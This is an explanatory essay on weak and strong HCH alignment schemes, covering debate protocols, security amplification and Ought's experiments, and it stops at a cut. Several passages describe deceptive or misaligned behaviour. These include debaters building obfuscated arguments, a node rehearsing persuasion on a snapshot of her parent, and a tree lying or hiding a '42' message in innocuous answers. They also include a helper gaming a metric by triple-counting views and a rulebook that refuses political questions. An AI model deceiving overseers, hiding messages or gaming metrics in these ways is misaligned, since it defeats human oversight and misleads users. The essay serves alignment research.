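In a weak tree, a node's whole claim fits in a message. When a copy replies that 300 × 5,019 is 1,505,700, a checker can do the multiplication herself without knowing how the copy did it. In a strong tree, the reply may be a pointer to a list of all 10,000 statements in the court record. Neither the node who returned the pointer nor the node who receives it has read the list. To check the list, somebody has to read its 250 pages and compare them with the 2,000 pages of the record.

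Sampling helps only if mistakes are common. If one entry in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including a wrong one. If only one of the 10,000 entries is wrong, the chance is 0.4%, even though the answer may depend on that entry.

### How far an honest mistake travels

A plain binary tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. A wrong answer from one leaf can affect only the people at the 10 nodes above it, any of whom may notice the error, and it never reaches the other 2,036 nodes.

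Now suppose the nodes share a pointer to a list of the people in the case, and the list confuses the two men called Harris. Every node who opens it, in any branch, gets the wrong man. Cross-checks also become less useful. If three branches each work out who Harris was, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three look him up in a list that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they will agree, and all three will be wrong 10% of the time.

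The two versions differ less than this suggests. Weak trees also share mistakes if the system stores and reuses answers, as a trained model in effect does. In the cell-by-cell simulation, a wrong answer about one cell at time 500 can affect three cells at time 501 and 201 cells at time 600. Copies of one person also tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the 10% error rate comes from a misreading that all three copies share, the majority is wrong nearly 6% of the time, even though the copies never communicate.

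Sharing also makes some mistakes easier to prevent. Comparing the statements about each event takes 95,000 comparisons of two statements each. Without the list, nodes would have to interpret the witnesses' words 190,000 times, with a new chance of error each time. The list reduces this to 10,000 entries that have to be correct.

Long computations are fragile under either set of rules. If a task takes 10,000 steps and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there will be ten mistakes on average, and the chance that every step is right is about 0.005%. Having three copies do each step and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 97%, but only if the copies' mistakes were independent. Ought concludes that a growing system has to become more reliable as well as more capable.

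Pointers help when they reduce the number of answers that must be right. With pointers, a 1,000-step run of a Turing machine takes about 1,000 nodes. If each node has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. If nodes instead ask about one cell at a time, about a million answers can affect the result, and the chance that all of them are right is practically zero.

### Records that change

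Data behind a pointer never changes, and neither do the messages a snapshot has received, so a checker who opens either sees exactly what the node saw. Ought prefers snapshots to shared editable state because they keep a node's duty simple. They are also easier to check. If nodes could edit a shared record, a checker who found the elder Harris named in it couldn't tell whether his name was there when the node read it.

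A log of edits could solve this, but it would have to record more than the edits:

- the old and new text of each change, and their order
- who made each change, and what she had seen when she made it
- which version each node read
- which later answers relied on what she read

Without the last two, someone who finds a bad edit can undo it but can't trace what it affected. A node may have read the bad entry, drawn a conclusion from it and passed that conclusion on in plain text that doesn't mention the record. A log that covers all this gives every version of the record a permanent identity, which pointers to unchanging data already provide. Ought's persistent workspaces need similar bookkeeping to work out which answers are out of date.

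### Letting the tree examine itself

Ought addresses failures that no single node can see with a command called "reflect", which turns the entire tree of workspaces into data and gives the node a pointer to it. The person at that node can then ask copies of herself about the computation, just as she might ask them about a book. The command depends on pointers because a record of 2,047 workspaces wouldn't fit in a message.

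If the record includes the nodes above her, it can replace some follow-up messages. A node who wants to know which unit her parent would prefer can have a copy look through the parent's workspace and work it out, as long as the parent has written down what matters.

In the court record example, the root could ask whether anyone had filed the same event under two different headings. With 500 headings, there are 124,750 pairs to check, more than the 95,000 comparisons in the original task. The people checking them would see as little of the case as the people who did the filing, and might have no better reason to connect a van with a lorry.

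Ought recognises that this may be circular. A tree that could reason well about large computations could use that ability to find out why its own fail. But reasoning about a large computation is itself a large problem, and the tree may not be able to solve it until reflection already works.

In its practical proposal, Ought reduces the question to how large a computation can get before it needs reflection and how large a computation reflection requires. If the second is larger, Ought says, "we are in trouble". Suppose trees are reliable up to 2,000 nodes. If examining a tree takes a tenth as many nodes as building it, a reliable tree can examine one of 20,000 nodes. If it takes three times as many, examining any tree of more than 2,000 nodes takes more than 6,000, and that examination needs examining in turn. Ought calls this an empirical question and gives no measurements.

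### Mistakes that nobody can find

Reflection also assumes that people have some way to decide where to look for a mistake, and that they will recognise it if they look in the right place. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported cases where there was no good way to decide where to look. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. They call this an obfuscated argument. It has very few flawed steps and is too long to search.

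They describe how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false conclusion F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Together they would prove F. Exactly one of them is false, but her opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge who picks a claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

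Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show it isn't prime, but nobody knew its factors. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and keeps dividing the ranges like this. Her opponent knows she is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor without solving a problem that nobody had solved. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge had no such clue in their physics arguments about icebergs and a ball on a string.

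A weak tree could divide up these ranges in plain text, so pointers don't create the obfuscation problem. When a reader asked what obfuscation meant for amplification, a reply under the post said the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. An honest node could produce such a decomposition by accident. We can't always tell a tree that goes wrong this way from one that reaches the right answer by a good decomposition unless we unpack the whole tree.

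Snapshots did help with a different problem in these debates, which was that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater at the moment she makes a statement, so that her opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the debater. The opponent's question is a follow-up message used for checking. For human debaters, they proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

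This fixed the ambiguity but not the obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument.

### How many checks an argument needs

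Later theoretical work looked for ways to keep debaters from gaining by obfuscation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers testing whether a debater can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. For example, her opponent could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of her whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, the opponent can produce the factor. The copy must not have seen the debate, so this test needs the fresh copies of weak HCH instead of snapshots. It also needs test questions that look like the real ones but have answers the opponent secretly knows, and the post describes problems for which such questions are too hard to make.

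*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the opponent admit that she doesn't know where the flaw is. The prover splits her claim into parts, and the estimator, her opponent, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains little by lying.

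The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win covers only stable arguments, in which a small chance of error in each part can't make the conclusion much less certain. A long proof that needs every step to be right doesn't qualify. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra part. A July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, caused by how that preprint defined stability.

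Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measure how much checking an argument needs. Suppose someone says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority do. If that conclusion is wrong, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random finds a mistake at least a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of the 99 support it, one mistake is enough to change the result, and a random check may have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it.

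The general measure is the argument's sensitivity. Each answer gets a weight, and any set of mistakes that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the answers that meets this condition. In the 66-paper case, each supporting paper can have a weight of 1/17, which gives a total of about 4. If a conclusion needs all n answers to be true, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is n.

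In Li and colleagues' protocol, one debater splits her claim into parts. Her opponent either shows that the split is too sensitive, which wins him the debate, or picks one part at random, with probability proportional to its weight. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. The opponent doesn't have to know where the mistake is. If the sensitivity at each level is ρ and there are d levels, a single run exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs about ρᵈ runs to have a good chance of exposing it. For a tree with five levels, that is about ρ⁵ runs.

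| How each node reaches her conclusion | Sensitivity | Leaves in the tree | Runs needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 answers support it and a majority is enough | About 4 | 9.5 billion | 900 |
| All of 10 answers must be true | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 of 99 answers support it and a majority is enough | 50 | 9.5 billion | 300 million |

When every answer has to be right, the method is no better than checking every leaf. Li and colleagues also prove that if the only way to test a leaf is to ask a person, no other method can do substantially better, even if the checker can see the entire tree and has an honest debater to help. Reflection gives nodes a view of the entire tree, so under these assumptions it can't substantially reduce the number of human judgments either. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols can't treat human judgment as a black box.

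Their proof assumes that every leaf has a different question. A strong tree can be easier to check when questions repeat. If the question at 1,000 leaves is whether the same entry is correct, one judgment settles them all. The Turing machine with 30 possible views is an extreme case. Its result depends on every step, but people have to judge only 30 of them, and software can confirm that the rest are repeats.

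Interpreting a court record is much less repetitive, and the amount of checking depends on what the tree concludes. If the tree reports that pages 812 and 1,344 contradict each other, a checker can read the two passages and whatever else she needs to identify Harris. If it reports that no two witnesses contradict each other, that could be wrong because of a single mistake in any of the 10,000 entries or 95,000 comparisons, or because an event was filed under two headings.

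## Do messages and pointers make it easier for harmful content to spread?

Some texts might make a person in the tree stop trying to help, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake is still trying. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes someone to stop behaving cooperatively. His example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group. Threats and trickery might have the same effect.

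Adding copies of a person helps only when their failures are random. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies is very unlikely to contain more than one with that urge on the same day, so the rest can keep the group behaving well. But a clever argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt every copy that reads it. He uses "security amplification" for the problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

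### Splitting a dangerous question into safe ones

Christiano hopes that simple questions can't contain an attack. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 on some scale, and people can split every question above 25 into simpler ones. If the group receives a question of complexity 40 and each person sees only a piece of it, nobody reads the attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than 40, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

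A weak tree fails at the first step if the root question is an attack, because the person at the root has to read the question before she can split it. Christiano's plan therefore depends on pointers, which let her receive the question as the label #1 and ask others about its parts.

He measures a question's complexity by its rarity. If µ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person asked to pick a question at random picks Q, then the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, the person picks by taking a random question and choosing one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion gets at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. It is therefore simpler than the question it came from if all the questions that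 lead to it are together more than 32 times as likely as that one. For this to happen, someone who sees only the subquestion must be missing about five bits of information about where it came from.

Pointers make this easier to achieve. "When did the Spanish flu happen?" comes up only in questions about the Spanish flu, but "When did #1 happen?" could come from a question about any event. Christiano says there is "no way" that his definition of complexity is the right one and expects a better one is possible.

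People can partly test whether the simplest questions are safe. Christiano calculates that ten people, each producing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, would produce about two million in a year. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A year of such work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing at least 20 million random questions, and perhaps two billion. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

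### How little should each person see?

These numbers allow very little text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and more than 10³⁰ eight-word phrases. William Saunders used comparisons like this to distinguish two pictures of the person at a node that readers of Christiano's work often confuse.

In high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as she can in that time, and uses everything she knows. In low-bandwidth oversight, everything she reads, including the answers to her subquestions, has to come from a small, fixed set of possible inputs. She can pass on other material without looking at it. Since the set is finite, someone could record her response to every input and replace her with a lookup table. Saunders therefore argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could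 do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

High-bandwidth oversight seems more likely to solve hard problems, because the nodes think as people normally do. Saunders objects that it isn't secure when the tree is large. A corrupted copy could easily pass on whatever corrupted her, and each extra copy adds another chance for corruption to start. If each node had a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, a tree of two million nodes, about the size of the brute-force search of the court record, would have an 86% chance of containing at least one corrupted node.

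Low-bandwidth oversight reduces this danger but also removes some of the tree's abilities. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano expects that after enough splitting, the tree may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He is willing to accept this if the tree can learn to use outside experts safely.

Christiano is more hopeful about recognising images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater might claim that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this by claiming that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of one ear. The claims get narrower until they concern a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a tree could reach the same verdict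 by working from the pixels up. Three rounds are weak evidence, though, and the tree would also have to find the relevant claims without a debater to suggest them.

Whether HCH is weak or strong doesn't determine its bandwidth. A weak tree with two-page messages is high-bandwidth, and a strong tree can be low-bandwidth if its nodes see only a few words at a time. But low-bandwidth oversight is of little use without pointers, since a root question in plain text could be no more than a few words long.

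### Reading a letter without seeing it

In meta-execution, a tree of people works out what a single node should do next. The material that node would have read is behind pointers, and each person in the tree opens only a small part of it.

Suppose page 1,500 of the court record is a letter that turns anyone who reads all of it against the court. In Ought's version of meta-execution, a node might open the letter and see only "the text that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 shows only "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5", so seeing even one letter requires opening another pointer. Ought suggests that if seeing the whole text would make a person malfunction, the tree may be able to avoid this by analysing the text piece by piece.

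Christiano illustrates the idea with a person who fails whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of her sees only the word "playing", and other nodes hold a pointer to that copy and can ask it about the word. They build a description such as "the claim that #1 does not have property #2", and may understand the sentence without anyone seeing those three words in a row. This method uses pointers to nodes as well as to data, so it uses most of what strong HCH adds.

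Somebody might still put the three words together while working out what the sentence means, and she can't avoid the phrase on purpose because she doesn't know it is dangerous. Christiano suggests that nodes vary their behavior at random, so that an attacker can't count on any particular unusual phrase appearing. If the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", he thinks nothing can be done.

A letter that persuades by argument is harder to make safe. Thirty nodes could each read 20 words of it and together report, accurately, that the writer accuses the court of taking bribes and says honest readers should conceal any contradiction in his evidence. The argument would then reach the people who decide what to do, even though nobody had read the whole letter.

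Christiano would therefore split up the evaluation as well. Nodes would ask whether #1 follows from #2 and #3, rather than read the argument and see whether it feels convincing. They would then examine a record of those steps to decide whether they should have been convinced. An argument might still convince people every time they reviewed how it had convinced them. He found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like that, and wasn't sure such an argument should count as an attack. He later added that meta-execution can't provide security amplification on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

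### A short label for a long attack

Pointers can also get an attack past the message cap. Suppose messages are limited to 280 characters and a harmful argument takes 2,000 words. Nobody in a weak tree can send it in one message, but a node in a strong tree can just write "See #1". A node who would have stopped the argument if she had read it may then pass it on unread.

Pointers can expose fewer people or more, depending on who opens them. If a one-page letter has to travel down ten levels in plain text, everyone on the way reads it, whereas a pointer lets it reach the person at the bottom without anyone else reading it. But if 1,000 nodes in different branches open the same pointer, 1,000 copies of one person read the same attack. As with a shared mistake, comparing their answers may not reveal it.

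A safe limit has to cover everything the person at a node sees, including the contents of any pointers she opens. Ought proposes a fixed limit on the visible part of each workspace, so that designers can treat her behaviour as a response to one of a finite number of possible views. But if she opens a harmful argument one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph replacing the last on her screen, every view is within the limit and she still remembers the earlier paragraphs. The limit would only work if a new worker took over before she had read enough to be convinced, and if the notes passed between them were also short.

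### More chances to persuade

Follow-up messages are a separate danger because Christiano defines an attack as a *sequence* of messages. If each message is one of 10⁸ possibilities, there are 10³² possible sequences of four, more than the number at which he feels unsafe. So a limit that makes one message safe may not make a short conversation safe.

Suppose the node who read the letter on page 1,500 wants to hide the contradiction. Under the weak rules, she can reply only once. If her parent has doubts, the parent asks a fresh copy, who has no stake in the earlier answer. Under the strong rules, the parent may return to the same node, who can answer each doubt. If the node's pointer is in a shared list, people in distant branches can consult her too, and she can tailor her explanation to each person's question.

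Because she is a snapshot, correcting her in one conversation doesn't correct her for everyone else. The old pointer still leads to the version who trusts the letter. But she also can't learn from practice, so after 500 conversations she is no better at persuading people than she was at the start, unless someone tells her what worked.

A misleading node can use a pointer to practise on a snapshot of someone else, such as her parent at the moment the parent asked the question. If one argument fails, she can return to the same snapshot and try another. The real parent, who is waiting for the answer, remembers none of these attempts. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of working, she has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 attempts, and she can put it in her reply. It will probably work again, because the real parent is in the same state of mind as the snapshot. In a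 weak tree, she could practise on fresh copies, but she would have to guess what her parent already knew and thought.

Honest nodes can use snapshots as well. Several people can ask the node who read the letter different questions and compare her answers, much as debaters can question a saved copy of an opponent. Pointers to her make this possible, but they also bring more people into contact with her. Designers could let only nodes assigned to check her hold such pointers, but then other nodes couldn't ask her an innocent question about page 1,500.

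### Ideas that people keep passing on

Harmful content can also spread without anyone intending it. Nodes repeat some ideas and drop others, so a large tree selects for ideas that people tend to repeat, whether or not they are true. Christiano warns that these patterns "may themselves become powerful incorrigible consequentialists". A consequentialist here is anything that chooses actions for their results, and it is incorrigible if it doesn't cooperate with people who want to correct it.

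A note might read "Include this note in every question, because answers that ignore it are unreliable." Nodes who believe it will copy it. If some of them reword it, the versions that persuade more people will become more common. A version with an added instruction to choose subquestions that need many helpers will reach more people and also affect how the tree works on its problem.

A commenter in a later discussion compared such ideas to attractors, the states a system returns to after a small disturbance. For example, a note survives if one person leaves out half of it and the next fills in the rest from common sense. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, because a small copying error would stop it working. The commenter expected the ideas that spread successfully to look like ordinary human nature taken to an extreme, which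 would make them hard to recognise as attacks.

In a weak tree, people have to restate an idea in every message, within the cap. Suppose each person asks ten subquestions, and an idea has a 5% chance of getting into each one and being accepted there. Each person who holds the idea then passes it to 0.5 people on average, and it dies out. If the chance is 20%, each passes it to two people on average, so the number who hold it doubles at every level and reaches about 1,000 after ten. Caps and rewording reduce the chance, while a pointer increases it by attaching an exact copy of the idea using only a few characters. The idea stops dying out when the chance reaches 10%, and nothing in the weak rules keeps it below that.

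Ideas also move up the tree through answers. If each parent has a 50% chance of repeating an idea in her own answer, the idea has a 1 in 1,024 chance of climbing ten levels. If each has a 90% chance, it climbs that far about a third of the time. Any parent who finds the idea convincing can also include it in her next subquestions, which spreads it to new branches.

A short cap on message length doesn't rule out long arguments. A graduate student who wrote about this risk thought a convincing case for a new worldview would be much harder to make in 280 characters than in a book. A critic replied that the first 280 characters only have to get the parent to ask another question. After 20 such exchanges, the parent has read 5,600 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. This is harder in a weak tree, because a different copy gives each answer and has to be convinced too. But it is still possible unless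 there is also a limit on how much a node may read in total.

### Plans that nobody in the tree intended

Goal-directed behaviour can also arise from a series of sensible steps. Christiano's example is a node who asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The answer is a plan that serves the description. If the description is wrong, the plan may go against the user's wishes, and no step involves checking with her. In a more ordinary example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the operator wants YouTube to earn more, one group of helpers suggests increasing views, and another group does this by counting every view three times.

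Both cases need only plain questions and answers, so they can happen in a weak tree. A weak tree can also run a planning program that nobody in it recognises. When people simulate a Turing machine by asking about one cell at a time, each person sees only a few symbols, while the program as a whole might be choosing actions to achieve some goal. Pointers let the tree run the same program with far fewer nodes, so they make both useful work and unwanted planning more efficient.

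A node might also start such a program deliberately, without knowing where it will lead. The graduate student imagined a node who runs an automated theorem prover and gets back a proof that many copies of her will be tortured unless she answers in a certain way. One proposed safeguard is a rulebook that forbids open-ended searches and requires people to decline questions about politics or how to respond to threats. Another is to have extra nodes read the others' work and remove anyone who has stopped cooperating, which would roughly double the resources needed.

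By the student's account, Christiano expects deliberate safeguards to keep pace with harmful ideas as the tree grows, because people design the safeguards for a purpose while the harmful ideas turn up by accident. This is a good reason for optimism about accidents, but a weaker one if someone outside the tree is looking for attacks. A reader pointed out that an opponent could use a computer to find a message that looks innocent but leads the tree to produce a harmful question later. The student replied that the proposal assumed no such opponent had access to the tree. The same reader objected that people would be left without the tree's help on the political and strategic questions the rulebook made it decline. Monitors may also have to read an attack themselves to judge a node who may have read it.

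Christiano thinks reliability and security amplification can probably deal with ideas that spread through the group, since both can be applied to groups as well as individuals. He also says the subject feels "pretty complicated and confusing" and that tools for analysing it are missing. For plans that arise from innocent steps, he says the person must not only be sensible but also know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid starting them. He expects this to go well only if researchers first understand the problem better.

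### Would the tree deceive us without being corrupted?

The critic who objected to the argument about 280 characters also argued that HCH is an agent with the values of the person in it, so it will lie, manipulate people or refuse to answer wherever she would in its position. If she knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it, the tree will answer "42" even when someone asks for the capital of France. Limiting the length of messages would not prevent this, because the behavior comes from her values.

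The less contrived worry is that a public-spirited person would return a cure for cancer instead of the answer to her question. The critic added that we can't infer how she would behave in the tree from how she behaves outside it. Someone who would never try to change the course of history might do so if she had a trillion dollars. A tree gives her far more thinking time than anyone has ever had, which could completely change her plans without changing her values.

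The student had expected the first such tree to be a meek research assistant that worked on whatever people asked. The critic didn't object to such an assistant but had seen no argument that this method would produce one. The reason for trusting HCH is that it imitates a trustworthy person, and a trustworthy person isn't always meek. If designers want the tree to stick to its task even when that person wouldn't, it has to stop imitating her in those cases, and they need a different reason to trust it there.

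Designers could accept only answers that stay on the subject. The critic thought that someone who badly wanted to send "42" would then look for another way. If she writes ten sentences about Paris and can phrase each one in two natural ways, she can choose between 1,024 versions, more than enough to encode a two-digit number for a reader who knows what to look for. Restricting her answers makes some of her plans less effective but doesn't change her motives.

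Low-bandwidth oversight offers a partial reply to this. A node who sees only that word #2 is a verb doesn't know that the world is at stake, so she has no reason to depart from her task. The tree's aims then depend much less on her values and much more on the procedure for splitting questions and combining answers. The critic had seen no argument that the person could be made reliably tool-like without losing the alignment that came from imitating her. If someone managed it, the critic thought, the result should probably no longer be called HCH.

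## What has been found when people and language models work in such trees?

Nobody appears to have compared weak and strong HCH directly, by giving the same nodes the same questions under both sets of rules. The evidence comes from experiments that use some of those rules. Ought had people work in trees and chains between 2018 and 2020, and since 2025 researchers have built similar trees out of language models. Some of these experiments gave nodes pointers to data, but none let a node question a snapshot of another node.

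### Reading comprehension in a tree

Ought built two prototypes in the first half of 2018 (Ought, 2018). Mosaic is a web app in which people create trees of questions and answers with pointers. Patchwork is a command-line program for working out how such a system should handle many users and automate repeated work. By July, only single users had tried Mosaic, and only informally. Ought planned to put about five people in a tree to see how much harder the work is when each person is isolated than when one person does the whole breakdown.

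In autumn 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online about once a week for seven one-hour sessions (Ought, 2018). In all but one, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each person saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to contribute. Any text a participant put in square brackets became a pointer. These rules come close to Hubinger's strong HCH, which allows pointers to text but not follow-up messages.

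Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, so the groups finished only a few. If those hours are elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labour was even greater. Some of the extra time came from how the sessions were run. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. The participants also hadn't settled basic habits, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a subquestion or return some of it.

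Ought wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that these participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but reluctant to conclude anything else. The sessions are also a poor test of pointers, because one person can easily read a whole SAT passage. The pointers only got around a limit that the experimenters had imposed.

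To finish more trees, Ought began letting people with full background information and no time limit answer the subquestions that seemed easiest, leaving the hard ones to the tree. This saves a lot of work, but a tree completed this way doesn't show that factored cognition can handle the question unless the experimenters were right about which subquestions were easy.

Another test of pointers went much better. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a successor to Patchwork called Affable, which records what a person does in a workspace and repeats it when the same situation comes up. He used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After those two examples, Affable could evaluate every other expression without him, including some that loop forever. He confirmed this by reading the recorded actions as program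 code.

Elkins had shown in practice that a few human decisions can cover an unlimited number of cases when the details stay behind pointers. He could do this because he already had an exact procedure for the nodes to follow. The people answering SAT questions had to work one out in 90-second stretches.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Over the same months, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay, in which programmers worked one after another rather than in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems solved by writing code. The next programmer then took over the notes in a Google document and the code in a shared editor. Ought's taxonomy calls this iteration. Programmers could also change what earlier ones had left, so the workspace was a form of shared editable state.

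By Ought's count at the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four. This result is better than it sounds, because the attempts added up to only about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one. Many chains stopped early, and only 25 problems had at least five attempts. Some players also couldn't have solved the problems alone, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the ten-minute turns.

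In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total and made substantial progress. But one line of the code was wrong, and it was still there when the last player finished. To find the error, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. In strong HCH, a later player could have asked whoever wrote the line what it was for, but she would have had to suspect the line first.

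One player recalled opening ten-page documents and spending his whole turn reading them. Pointers would not have helped him, because he could already open any document he wanted and lacked only the time to read it. He made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem. A step like this is a good weak-HCH question because it can be understood on its own.

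Ought noticed other habits that seemed to help, such as spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player and writing tests for each part of the program. Tests are particularly important when the players are strangers, because a player who inherits code has no other quick way to check whether she can rely on it. But most players took several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's turn instead of getting as far as possible in their own. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about beginners but little about what a practised team could do.

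### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people break down a task in order to complete it to having them break down the job of deciding which of two answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Trees that produce an interesting answer are extremely large, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. In training, if a model can't imitate a person exactly, examples of good answers don't show which of its own imperfect answers is better, whereas an evaluation does.

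In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out a reviewer's opinion of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge had to choose between their answers in the same way. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it. The judges were isolated much like nodes in weak HCH, but they relied on two experts who, unlike anyone in a weak tree, had seen the whole text.

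These trees grew too large as well. After more than two months and 195 assignments by 22 people on 42 subquestions, one tree still had no verdict on the original question. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. This keeps the game short, but it requires the honest expert to know where the other has gone wrong. Barnes and Christiano's later debates about physics showed that the honest expert may not know this.

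Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but most of what they came up with was specific to album reviews and the rules of the game. It decided that a few people would have to work out strategies full-time and test them on very small trees first.

### One step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most carefully measured of Ought's experiments. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she thought was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. She then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument's steps.

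Each judge saw a single step. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. No judge could open the review or ask anyone a question, so this is the Ought experiment closest to pure weak HCH.

The judges made 2,722 judgments about 49 arguments. For comparison, some saw the claim with no argument, and others saw it with quotations but no subclaims.

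| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. Splitting the argument into steps therefore helped, and people who each saw a small part of it could together catch most of the false claims. But the last two rows are almost the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra layer of subclaims helped.

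The figures in the table also make the results look better than they were. Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the judgments, looking for settings that let few false claims through. The results depend heavily on that choice, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. If a step passes when roughly three-quarters of its judges give it better than even odds, the full argument is right only 59% of the time. The employees who wrote the claims also knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited arguments of this size.

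The mistakes are better evidence than the totals of what the strong rules might add. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Quotations from a review seemed to support it because they called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and he mentions elsewhere that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through the review, and the person arguing against the claim could only use short quotations.

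A judge with a pointer to the review could have looked for the characters' ages, and one who could question the person who chose the opposing quotations might have learned immediately what was wrong. Ought proposed a simpler remedy, letting that person explain her objection in words, but hadn't yet tried it.

A more common failure would be harder to fix with pointers. Ought examined nine false claims that had got past judges and found that in eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that he was excited about the politics. He was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nobody could show this gap by quoting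 a line. A pointer would let a judge search the review for the missing support, but she would have to read the whole review to be sure the support wasn't there.

### Would copies coordinate better than people?

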